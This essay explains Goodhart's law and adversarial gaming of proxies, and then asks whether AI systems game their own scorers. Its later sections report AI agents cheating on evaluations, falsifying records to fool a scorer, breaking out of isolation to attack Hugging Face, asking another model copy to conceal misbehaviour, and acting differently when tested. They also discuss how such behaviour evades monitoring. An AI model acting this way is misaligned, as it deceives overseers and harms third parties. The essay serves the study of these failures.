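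The players' agent wanted commissions before the coach got involved. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by paying for the proxy, so the agent's goal changes from A to A + M. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to kill them, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. The breeders changed the supply of cobras, which the authorities had treated as given. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the payment only by selecting. For example, a school paid for a high average exam mark can enter only its best pupils.

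### A score that people can game

How much people game a score usually depends on how much the score matters. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a model with this property. Suppose a club gives each applicant a training grant in proportion to their forecast ability, and the forecast is b times their score. An applicant can raise the score by an amount a at a cost of a²/(2h), where h is the applicant's gaming ability. This brings in an extra b · a. The gain minus the cost is largest at a = b · h, so the club observes

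M = G + b · h.

Let ability have mean 0 and variance 1, and let h vary independently between people with variance s. The club knows the average h and subtracts its effect, so from here on h stands for a person's distance from that average. The error then has variance s · b², which grows with the weight the club gives the score. If the club refits its forecast to the scores it now receives, the shrinkage factor from the normal model becomes

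1 / (1 + s · b²).

The forecast misses by bM − G = (b − 1)G + b²h, so the average squared error is (1 − b)² + s · b⁴. The table shows four weights for s = 4.

| How the club chooses the weight | Weight b | Weight a refit would then suggest | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From data collected before the grants | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |
| By ignoring the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At the equilibrium, where refitting changes nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
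| By committing to the best fixed weight | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Before the grants, nobody has a reason to game the score, so M equals G and the score is a perfect proxy. A club that relies on data from that period gives the score a weight of 1 and, once the grants begin, does four times worse than if it had ignored the score.

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best fixed weight is below any positive equilibrium weight. They divide the squared error into the part that remains with the best use of the scores and the part that comes from using the scores badly. At the equilibrium the second part is zero, so a slightly lower weight barely increases it. But the lower weight discourages gaming, which reduces the first part by more. In the example, moving from 0.5 to 0.42 cuts the first part from 0.50 to 0.41 and raises the second from 0 to 0.05.

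For a fixed distribution, a known correct model gave the regulator both accurate forecasts and the best choice. Here, the club's forecasts at equilibrium are accurate on average, but it could do better with a rule whose forecasts are too close to the mean. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because it compared rules that use the same data, and here each rule produces its own data. The guarantee still holds if the club applies it to the choice of rule and then keeps to that rule.

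The club will find it hard to keep to the lower weight, because once the scores are in, a weight of 0.59 would give better forecasts. If applicants expect the club to switch to 0.59, they will game more. Frankel and Kartik add that competition may force a bank to use the equilibrium weight, because deliberately underusing credit data would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Their result can also reverse if the regulator values gaming ability itself, as a college might value skill at preparing for tests.

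### When refitting does not settle

A regulator who notices that people have adapted will usually collect new data and refit. With s = 4 and a starting weight of 1, yearly refits give weights of 0.20, 0.86, 0.25 and 0.80, and then approach 0.5 very slowly. To first order, each refit near the equilibrium turns a deviation d into −2(1 − b) · d, where b is the equilibrium weight, so deviations shrink only if b is above one half, which requires s to be below 4.

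When s is above 4, refitting never settles. With s = 6.25, the weight ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2. After a year of low weight the scores look trustworthy, so the club relies on them, and applicants respond by gaming them. The squared error alternates between 2.60 and 0.65, so on average the club does worse than if it had ignored the score. The club could avoid this alternation by moving only halfway to each refitted weight. Each refit then multiplies the deviation by b − ½, whose absolute value is always less than ½.

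*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such loops in general. It writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from its own use, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that would result from that model's use. In the grants example, the weight of 0.5 is stable and 0.42 is optimal.

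Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes. Suppose a road would carry 1,000 cars if nobody forecast the traffic, and one driver stays away for every two cars in the forecast. If each forecast repeats the last count, the forecasts run 1,000, 500, 750, 625 and settle at about 667. γ and β are equal in this example, so the condition is met if adding one car to the forecast changes the traffic by less than one car. If three drivers stayed away for every two cars in the forecast, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

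*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if the loss or the response fails any of the theorem's conditions. The grant example fails one of them, because the squared error doesn't curve for an applicant who scores zero. Retraining still converges there when s is below 4, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

A stable model may not exist. Suppose a school helps a pupil only if it forecasts a chance of graduating of at most one half, and that pupils who get help always graduate while the others never do. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1, because each forecast leads to the opposite outcome. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) solve this problem by choosing between models at random. If the school picks evenly between a forecast of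 exactly one half and one just above it, no single forecast would have fitted the resulting records appreciably better. They prove that a stable mixture exists however people respond, and that many ordinary learning algorithms produce one, namely those whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

Stability concerns only the forecasts, though. Under the stable mixture, half the pupils fail, while a school that always forecast exactly one half would help everyone, and all would graduate. Performative optimality can also conflict with what people want. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, forecasts partly fulfil themselves, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate and so makes default likelier. Suppose two groups of borrowers would default with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 if the bank's forecasts had no influence. Each forecast above one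 half raises the true probability, and each forecast below one half lowers it, by a fifth of the forecast's distance from one half. The stable forecasts are 0.75 and 0.25, and both are correct. The optimal forecasts are more extreme because they make defaults easier to predict. They are about 0.83 and 0.17, although the true probabilities are then 0.77 and 0.23.

### What a model of the adversary restores

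If the regulator knows exactly how people will respond, gaming may not reduce its accuracy at all. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works out such a case. Everyone can raise their score by a at the same known cost, c · a²/2. If the forecast gives the score a weight of b, everyone raises their score by b/c, so every forecast is too high by b²/c. The statistician subtracts this amount, and the forecasts are as good as if nobody had gamed the score. This corresponds to s = 0 in the grants example.

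Each person still spends b²/(2c) on gaming and gains nothing. Anyone who stopped would be scored too low, because the correction assumes that everybody games. Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging several models reduces this waste. If one model gives test A a weight of 1 and another gives test B a weight of 1, their average gives each test a weight of one half, and the total cost of gaming falls by half.

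*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats yes-or-no decisions as a game. In its example, a school admits children partly by the number of books their parents own, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can buy books and leave them unread. In the game, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant may then change a candidate's features at a cost. Jury aims to classify candidates by their original features.

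When everyone faces the same costs, Jury can raise the passing score. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), candidates deserve to pass if their true score is at least 50. If buying up to two points is worthwhile for each candidate, a passing score of 52 passes exactly those who deserve it, but those who start at 50 or 51 have to pay for points even though they already deserved to pass.

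This stops working when some candidates can game more easily than others and Jury can't tell which ones. If some can add twelve points by gaming, a bar of 52 admits those with true scores as low as 40. A bar of 62 keeps the undeserving ones out, but it also rejects everyone with an ordinary ability to game whose true score is between 50 and 59. As with the grants, the damage comes from variation in the ability to game, because Jury can't tell whether a high score reflects merit or gaming.

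Finding a good decision rule can be computationally intractable even when the game is fully known. Hardt and colleagues show how to learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the cost of moving from x to y is c₂(y) − c₁(x), or zero if that is negative. For general costs, they prove that even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Their method can still be useful when the cost function is only roughly known. They tested it on review spam from a Brazilian social network with a deliberately inexact cost function, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little.

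The grants example also tolerates some error in s. A club that believes s is 1 commits to a weight of 0.59. If s is really 4, the club's squared error is 0.65, which is worse than 0.46 but better than ignoring the score. If s is 25, the squared error is 3.2.

Misjudging how people game a proxy can be worse than misjudging how much they game it, because it can reverse the advice. Gamba and Hennesy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* considers borrowers who can improve a figure only by a fixed amount, at a cost that differs from borrower to borrower. If the figure predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender should give it more weight than honest data would justify. Every borrower then manipulates it, and the lender subtracts the fixed amount. Frankel and Kartik's club should instead give its proxy less weight, so a regulator who knows only that people will game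 a score can't tell whether to raise or lower its weight.

A regulator who doesn't know people's costs may be able to learn a rule from how they behave. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) measures this learning by Stackelberg regret, which is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight, given how people would have responded to that rule. This regret can be guaranteed to shrink even if an adversary chooses which people turn up. But the guarantee applies over many rounds, so it helps little with a single large decision, and the best fixed rule may itself be poor.

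All these results assume that the regulator's description of what people can do is complete. Perdomo and colleagues require the same model to produce the same distribution whenever somebody uses it, which fails once people discover a new trick. For example, the coach who knew that one timer in 1,000 was faulty valued a score of 5.8 most highly. If the bad timings instead come from runners who have learned to set their own times and know how he judges scores, they will all report 5.8. The coach is still right about how often bad timings occur, but he has modelled them as accidents. In a large pool he therefore forecasts an ability of 2.7 and nearly always picks a cheat, whose expected ability is 0.

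### Secrecy

If people don't know the rule, they can't tailor their behaviour to it. Garrabrant suggests in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that an employer might keep its performance metrics secret from its employees, though he doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary. In the grants example, perfect secrecy would make a weight of 1 ideal, because nobody would game the score.

But Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", since details of the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from who succeeds. Regulations may also require openness. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the usual assumption that candidates know the rule exactly, and has them estimate it from the data they can see.

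Secrecy can also hurt the people the regulator wants to select. The bar of 52 worked because deserving candidates knew how many points to buy. A candidate with a true score of 50 who guesses that the bar is 50 will buy none and fail. A candidate with a true score of 49 can't reach 52 even with better information, so in this case secrecy excludes only deserving people.

### Randomisation

Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that overcoming adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomisation. This is a game theory problem, and being unpredictable often helps in games. Unlike secrecy, randomisation can work when everybody knows the procedure, as long as nobody can predict the draw.

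Suppose the club prepares two tests, each with its own tricks, and picks one at random on the day. Working on either test then helps only half the time, so applicants raise each score by half as much. The variance of the error falls to a quarter, as if s had dropped from 4 to 1, and the lowest achievable squared error falls from 0.46 to 0.29. In a comment on Demski's post, Manheim suggested that such measures can make cheating so much work that it becomes easier to pursue the real goal.

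A lottery can also make the cutoff gradual. Suppose a candidate values admission at the cost of raising their score by 2.4 points. If Jury passes 40% of candidates who score 50, 80% of those who score 51 and everyone who scores 52 or more, each extra point raises the chance of admission by at most 40 percentage points, which is too little to justify its cost. No candidate then games the score or wastes money on raising it, but Jury rejects some deserving candidates.

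Randomisation also helps against the runners who set their own times. Suppose one runner in 1,000 can report any score and knows the coach's rule. These runners will report whatever score the coach prefers, so his best rule is to pick uniformly at random from everyone who scores above a certain threshold.

To find the line, let v be the average ability this rule achieves. Honest runners who score m have an average ability of m/2, so including them raises the average if m/2 is greater than v, and the line should be at 2v. All the cheats will be above it. Solving for v gives 1.72, which puts the line at about 3.45, and roughly one in eight of the runners above it is a cheat. When the bad timings were accidents, a coach who knew their frequency could get 2.7 from a pool of 100,000.

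The coach's best rule is a quantilizer that draws from the top 0.8% of scores. At a similar setting, the quantilizer's upper bound on harm was about twice the actual harm from accidental faults. Against these cheats, the bound equals the actual harm, because they put themselves in the group the coach draws from.

This defence works only if the share of cheats is fixed. If each cheat could enter 100 false names, the best achievable ability would fall to 0.66, and even that would require the coach to know about the false names. Manheim concludes that quantilizers and similar limits can stop a system from overoptimising by accident or exploiting others, but do not protect it from agents who exploit it. The example supports the narrower claim that a quantilizer limits the damage when adversaries control their own scores, but not when they can also change the distribution it draws from.

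### Very simple proxies

Garrabrant offers one defence that increases optimisation pressure. The regulator chooses a proxy so simple, and optimises it so hard, that adversaries have almost no control over the winning option. His example is a search for a plan to reach Mars. If the search uses a complicated standard, an adversary who can propose plans may suggest one that reaches Mars but contains something harmful. If the only standard is speed, a plan with a harmful addition that takes time loses to the same plan without it.

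The argument holds only if every harmful addition reduces speed and the search is thorough enough to find the plan that omits it. Even then, the regulator has no protection against extremal Goodhart, because the fastest plan might involve an acceleration that no passenger could survive. Garrabrant stresses that he does not consider this approach a good one and has nothing better to offer.

### Failures among several agents

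When several agents optimise at once, their proxies can fail even if no agent wants to exploit another. Manheim lists five kinds of failure, two of which can occur without conflict.

In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system into a state that none would have reached alone. Suppose ten fishing fleets each take 11 tonnes from a stock that collapses if the total exceeds 100. Each fleet's catch looks safe on its own, and a larger catch has always been better for each fleet. Manheim also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that responded to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. If each program sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, prices grow without limit when the product of the two multiples is above 1. The traffic forecasts also diverged because each response was larger than the change that caused it.

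In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals waste resources competing with each other. Scientists who all want more research done may spend so much time applying for shares of a fixed budget that less research gets done. Manheim notes that this can happen even if their goals are identical.

Adversarial optimisation exploits the victim's model. In one version, an opponent looks for options that are bad for the victim and hard to measure, then offers those. In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, the five worst happened to have the noisiest estimates, so they usually came top. An opponent can arrange this deliberately, making otherwise harmless regressional error harmful. Manheim gives the real example of Enron, an energy company that scheduled maintenance to its own advantage in a market that set electricity prices by a known procedure.

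An opponent can also attack the victim's data. In input spoofing, the opponent supplies false evidence, such as fake reviews or stock orders that a trader intends to cancel. In filtering, every record is true but the opponent hides some, as when traders move revealing transactions to private markets. Checking individual records can expose spoofing but not filtering. In goal co-option, the opponent gains control of the computer that the victim runs on and alters the victim's reward function, training labels or output, which a better proxy would not prevent.

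Manheim thinks such failures are in some sense unavoidable, because every agent has to simplify its model of the others. He gives the example of poker, where a bet reveals something about a player's cards, so players sometimes bet to mislead. To model an opponent accurately, a player also has to model how the opponent sees them, and the possibilities multiply with each additional player. This is a strong reason to doubt that a regulator can have an exactly correct model of its adversaries. An approximate model can still be useful, though, since the club that underestimated s by a factor of four did better than one that ignored the score.

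## Whether a trained AI system is an adversary to its own proxy

The runners who gamed the coach's test had their own goals, and an AI system trained to score well on a proxy might behave as they did. In 2022 Gao and colleagues wrote that their curves for overoptimised reward models did not capture adversarial Goodhart, because their language models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They attributed most of the eventual fall in quality to extremal Goodhart. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be able to manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might then break down, perhaps abruptly.

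"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, but this is little reassurance because the paper compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Whether the warning now applies depends on whether current systems involve a hard search for high proxy values or an adversary. A hard search finds the proxy's errors even if nothing in the search aims at them. An adversary has its own goal, knows something about the proxy and acts on that knowledge.

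### Search without intent

Yudkowsky compares a powerful optimiser to a genie that finds the loopholes in a wish. In Arbital's entry, he stresses that the genie doesn't have to be evil or know what the wisher meant. It selects for error just by selecting for high proxy values, even if it only improves its answer in small steps.

The outcome can still look like deceit. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Training made attempts that looked right more common because people approved of them, so we can explain the behaviour without supposing that the hand meant to mislead anyone.

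A commenter on Arbital's entry connects this kind of search with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a neural network give a wrong output. They are easiest to find when the input has many parts that a search can adjust. Suppose a reward model adds up 10,000 features of an answer, each with a weight of 1 or −1. None of these features matters to people, and each can move up or down by 0.01. If they move at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of 1. The largest error in a million random trials would be about 5. But a search that tries each feature both ways and keeps the higher-scoring setting needs only 10,000 comparisons to reach an error of 100.

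This search uses only the scores that the reward model returns. A developer who had tested the reward model on a million random variations would still have underestimated the error by a factor of 20. The sprinting coach is safer because he has a single score for each runner, with no features for a search to adjust.

The commenter also speculates that a system optimising a friend's values instead of one's own would do less damage, because friends share most of their concepts and differ mainly in how they weight them. If so, much of the problem would be teaching AI systems concepts as robust as people's. That would help against a neutral search, but not against a system that understood the concepts well and had another goal.

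### A system that knows its scorer

Garrabrant's example of such a system is an AI that makes a treacherous turn. The goal G is that the AI always does what people want. The proxy M is that it does so in training, while it is too weak to take over. The AI has some other goal, A, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue A later. A high M is then no evidence of a high G, however often the developers measure M.

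Such a goal could arise even if the developers' reward were perfect. Maier and colleagues dispute the common assumption that a trained system satisfies its training objective. They list three sources of error: the system may be unable to represent the best behaviour, the training data may differ from the cases it will meet, and training may stop before it finds the best fit. The difference in data matters most here, because many systems that behave alike on the training data behave differently elsewhere. In their example, an image classifier learned to associate foliage with insects and failed when insects appeared against other backgrounds. A system trained on M could likewise have learned to pursue G, M itself, or something else that correlated with M in training. Training could therefore produce an adversary, but this doesn't show that it is likely to.

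A system that pursues M itself is an intermediate case between a neutral search and a treacherous turn. Suppose it knows how its scorer works and aims only for a high score. It has no plan beyond the task and no ill will towards its designers, but it still counts as adversarial because its goal differs from theirs and it responds to the scoring rule.

Knowledge of the proxy affects the earlier guarantees in different ways.

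| Guarantee | Against a neutral search | Against a system that acts on what it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts and best choices from a correct model | Holds if the model covers every case the search reaches | Holds only if the model also predicts how the system responds to its scorer |
| Gains from selection when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal | Holds while the errors stay independent | Fails if the system creates errors where they serve it |
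| A quantilizer's limit on harm | Holds for any pattern of errors | Holds only if the system cannot influence the trusted distribution |
| Stopping when the proxy slows down | Holds if the bound on the angle is right | Fails if behaviour depends on something the bound omits, such as whether anyone is checking |
| Corrections learned by checking the winners | Improve with more checks | Fail if the system can tell which winners someone will check |

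### Cheating in a test of ability

Some evidence about current systems comes from tests where cheating interfered with the measurement. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases the model uncovered hidden information about how a task would be checked or about the expected answer.

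| How METR treats detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle figure's interval is almost 900 times the lower end, because discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

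Each method assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes finding a way round a task takes as much skill as doing it. Cheating that METR did not detect counts as success under all three methods, so even 11.3 hours is not a safe lower bound. METR instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

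The test does not show why the model cheated. METR believes that the instructions and surrounding software affect how often models cheat, so the measured rate applies only to those used in the test. But METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model neutrally searching for errors in a score would not need to do either.

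### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence concerns an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent (a language model that can act through software tools) has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret piece of data to prove it succeeded. During the test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

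Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

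Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete, since the benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours of making contact, agents had worked out how to produce the secret data without breaking in. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or falsify their records.

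Wijk and colleagues think that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas an earlier account in The Decoder reported that they did it to steal solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, lists finding solutions and obtaining shared credentials among the less common reasons. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one.

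The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked the transcripts. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the data they already had. The proxy M was therefore easier to exploit than they thought, and they spent days on a harder problem than the one they faced.

This mistake is some of the best evidence that the agents were not a neutral search, because a search guided only by actual scores cannot respond to a check that does not exist. The agents' behaviour depended on what they believed about the scorer, or at least on what they wrote about it in their reasoning, which the investigators could read.

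Training could be a neutral search and still produce AI systems that act as adversaries to their own proxies. Training that rewards high scores may favour systems that model the scorer and act on that model, especially if some of the scorers they meet in training check for cheating. Evolution had no aims either, and it produced animals that deceive each other.

### Two readings

One reading is that these agents searched hard for a passing score, knew they had to get past a scorer, and had no further aim. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their records. In every case they saw where an agent explained why, it wanted to fool the automated scorer. Their scans found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, the most serious being misleading descriptions attached to malicious code and files. One agent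 with access to somebody's email account asked the others whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first complied. An agent with a serious plan against its designers would hardly have been so scrupulous or discussed its cheating so openly.

The other reading is that the agents had goals opposed to their designers'. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons, but hardly any stopped. One acknowledged this, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been in contact for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. In about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a person or otherwise reporting what was happening, and none did.

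Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that were likely to end their tasks, so that others could learn from the result. This is hard to explain if each agent wanted only its own high score, although many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, and one described its utility as near zero. Another cancelled its experiment when it judged the risk to its task too great. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so an aim useful in training may have carried over to strangers with the same problem.

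The evidence favours the first reading if "opposed" means having a lasting plan, as in a treacherous turn. Nearly everything the agents did served to get a passing score for themselves or for other agents. But they were still adversaries in the sense that matters for the guarantees. OpenAI wanted to know what they could do within the rules, while the agents' goal was to pass, and they used what they believed about the scorer to make the result misleading.

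The investigation has weaknesses that affect this judgement. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

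### Evidence that would separate the readings

The two readings predict different behaviour in situations that the July attack did not include.

| Situation | A system that seeks the score | A system with a goal opposed to its designers' |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody scores the task | It has no reason to cheat | It still misbehaves where this serves its goal |
| It can get full credit by reporting that a task is impossible | It reports this | It reports this, but misbehaves elsewhere |
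| A high score conflicts with another aim | It protects the score | It gives up the score if the other aim matters more |
| A person might discover what it did | It hides this only if discovery would lower the score | It hides this whenever discovery would threaten its goal |

Developers could run such experiments by changing one condition at a time. For example, they could tell some agents that the scorer reads transcripts and others that it does not, and see whether the attempts to falsify records disappear. If the attempts disappear, the developers have learned what caused them and can hope to reduce them by changing the task.

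But misbehaviour in these experiments is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A system that misbehaves when no score is at stake shows that it has a goal other than a high score. Good behaviour may mean that the system has no such goal, or only that it recognised the experiment, which becomes a more serious possibility as systems get better at telling tests from ordinary use.

The training history could help, because it might show which rewards made the behaviour more common. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate this. The agreement also did not cover whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. They could not experiment on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate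 what "motives" drove the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR wants independent researchers to carry out or at least review these investigations.

With further training, a score-seeking system may also come to misbehave more broadly. The AI developer Anthropic reported in late 2025 that reward hacking learned in training can generalise in this way. The two readings may then describe stages in one system's development.

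For now, much of the evidence about these motives comes from the agents' written reasoning, which is itself a proxy for whatever drives their behaviour. METR welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training models against this reasoning, because such training would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. The agents in July tried to falsify records of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's practice may be why. If developers began to reward reasoning that looks innocent, models would produce more of it, and it would become a less reliable guide to their motives.

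### Error rates measured without pressure

Developers may argue that a system is safe because it rarely failed in tests. Suppose they give a system 3,000 tasks and it never cheats. If its true rate of cheating were 0.1%, there would be only a 5% chance of this result, so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this conclusion applies only to tasks like those in the test, with the same amount of search, and only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test.

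More search alone can defeat the argument, just as a larger pool of runners brought in more faulty timings. If the developers now generate 1,000 answers to each task and keep the one with the highest score, a cheating rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance that at least one answer cheats. If one does and the scorer overrates cheating, the developers will usually keep a cheating answer.

How often an agent cheats also depends on the mix of tasks. Imagine an agent that cheats on half of the tasks it cannot solve and on no others. In a test that contains only solvable tasks, it never cheats. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, about the share in ExploitGym, it cheats on 17.5% of all tasks. A developer who correctly measured the first rate and expected it to hold in the second test would badly underestimate the cheating.

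Against a neutral search, developers can solve much of this by measuring errors under the same pressure as in use. They can check the answers that win, include impossible tasks, and retrain the reward model on what they find. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the developers divide the total distance d from the original model into k equal stages and collect fresh judgements before each one, the final gold score becomes

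R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term is the gain from retraining. By this formula, quality with four stages peaks four times as far from the original model and four times as high. The formula assumes that α and β are the same at every stage, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become too short. In the formula, retraining does not change the α term, so it does not remove the regressional part of the error.

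If the system learns to recognise when somebody is measuring, α and β describe only its behaviour under measurement. Let r be the probability that it recognises a test. Suppose it never cheats in a test that it recognises, and otherwise cheats as often as in use. Then

rate in use = rate in tests / (1 − r).

If r is 99%, a cheating rate below 0.1% in tests guarantees only a rate below 10% in use. If the system always recognises tests, the results set no limit on the rate in use, even after three million test tasks. Developers could lower r by making tests resemble real work, or they could check a random sample of the system's work in use, but they would still have to know how much cheating their checks miss.

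METR found the faults it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol fairly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them and would probably have noticed worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A system whose faults training has removed and one that hides its faults perfectly are equally likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record should not change anyone's estimate of which one they have. METR adds that tests before release cannot settle the matter, and that investigators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

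Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. This is less of an obstacle when the search is neutral, because developers who can measure the goal and undo a step can increase optimisation gradually and go back if performance on the goal falls. But a system that behaves differently when measured can pass the check at every step, and performance can then fall after developers have stopped measuring it.
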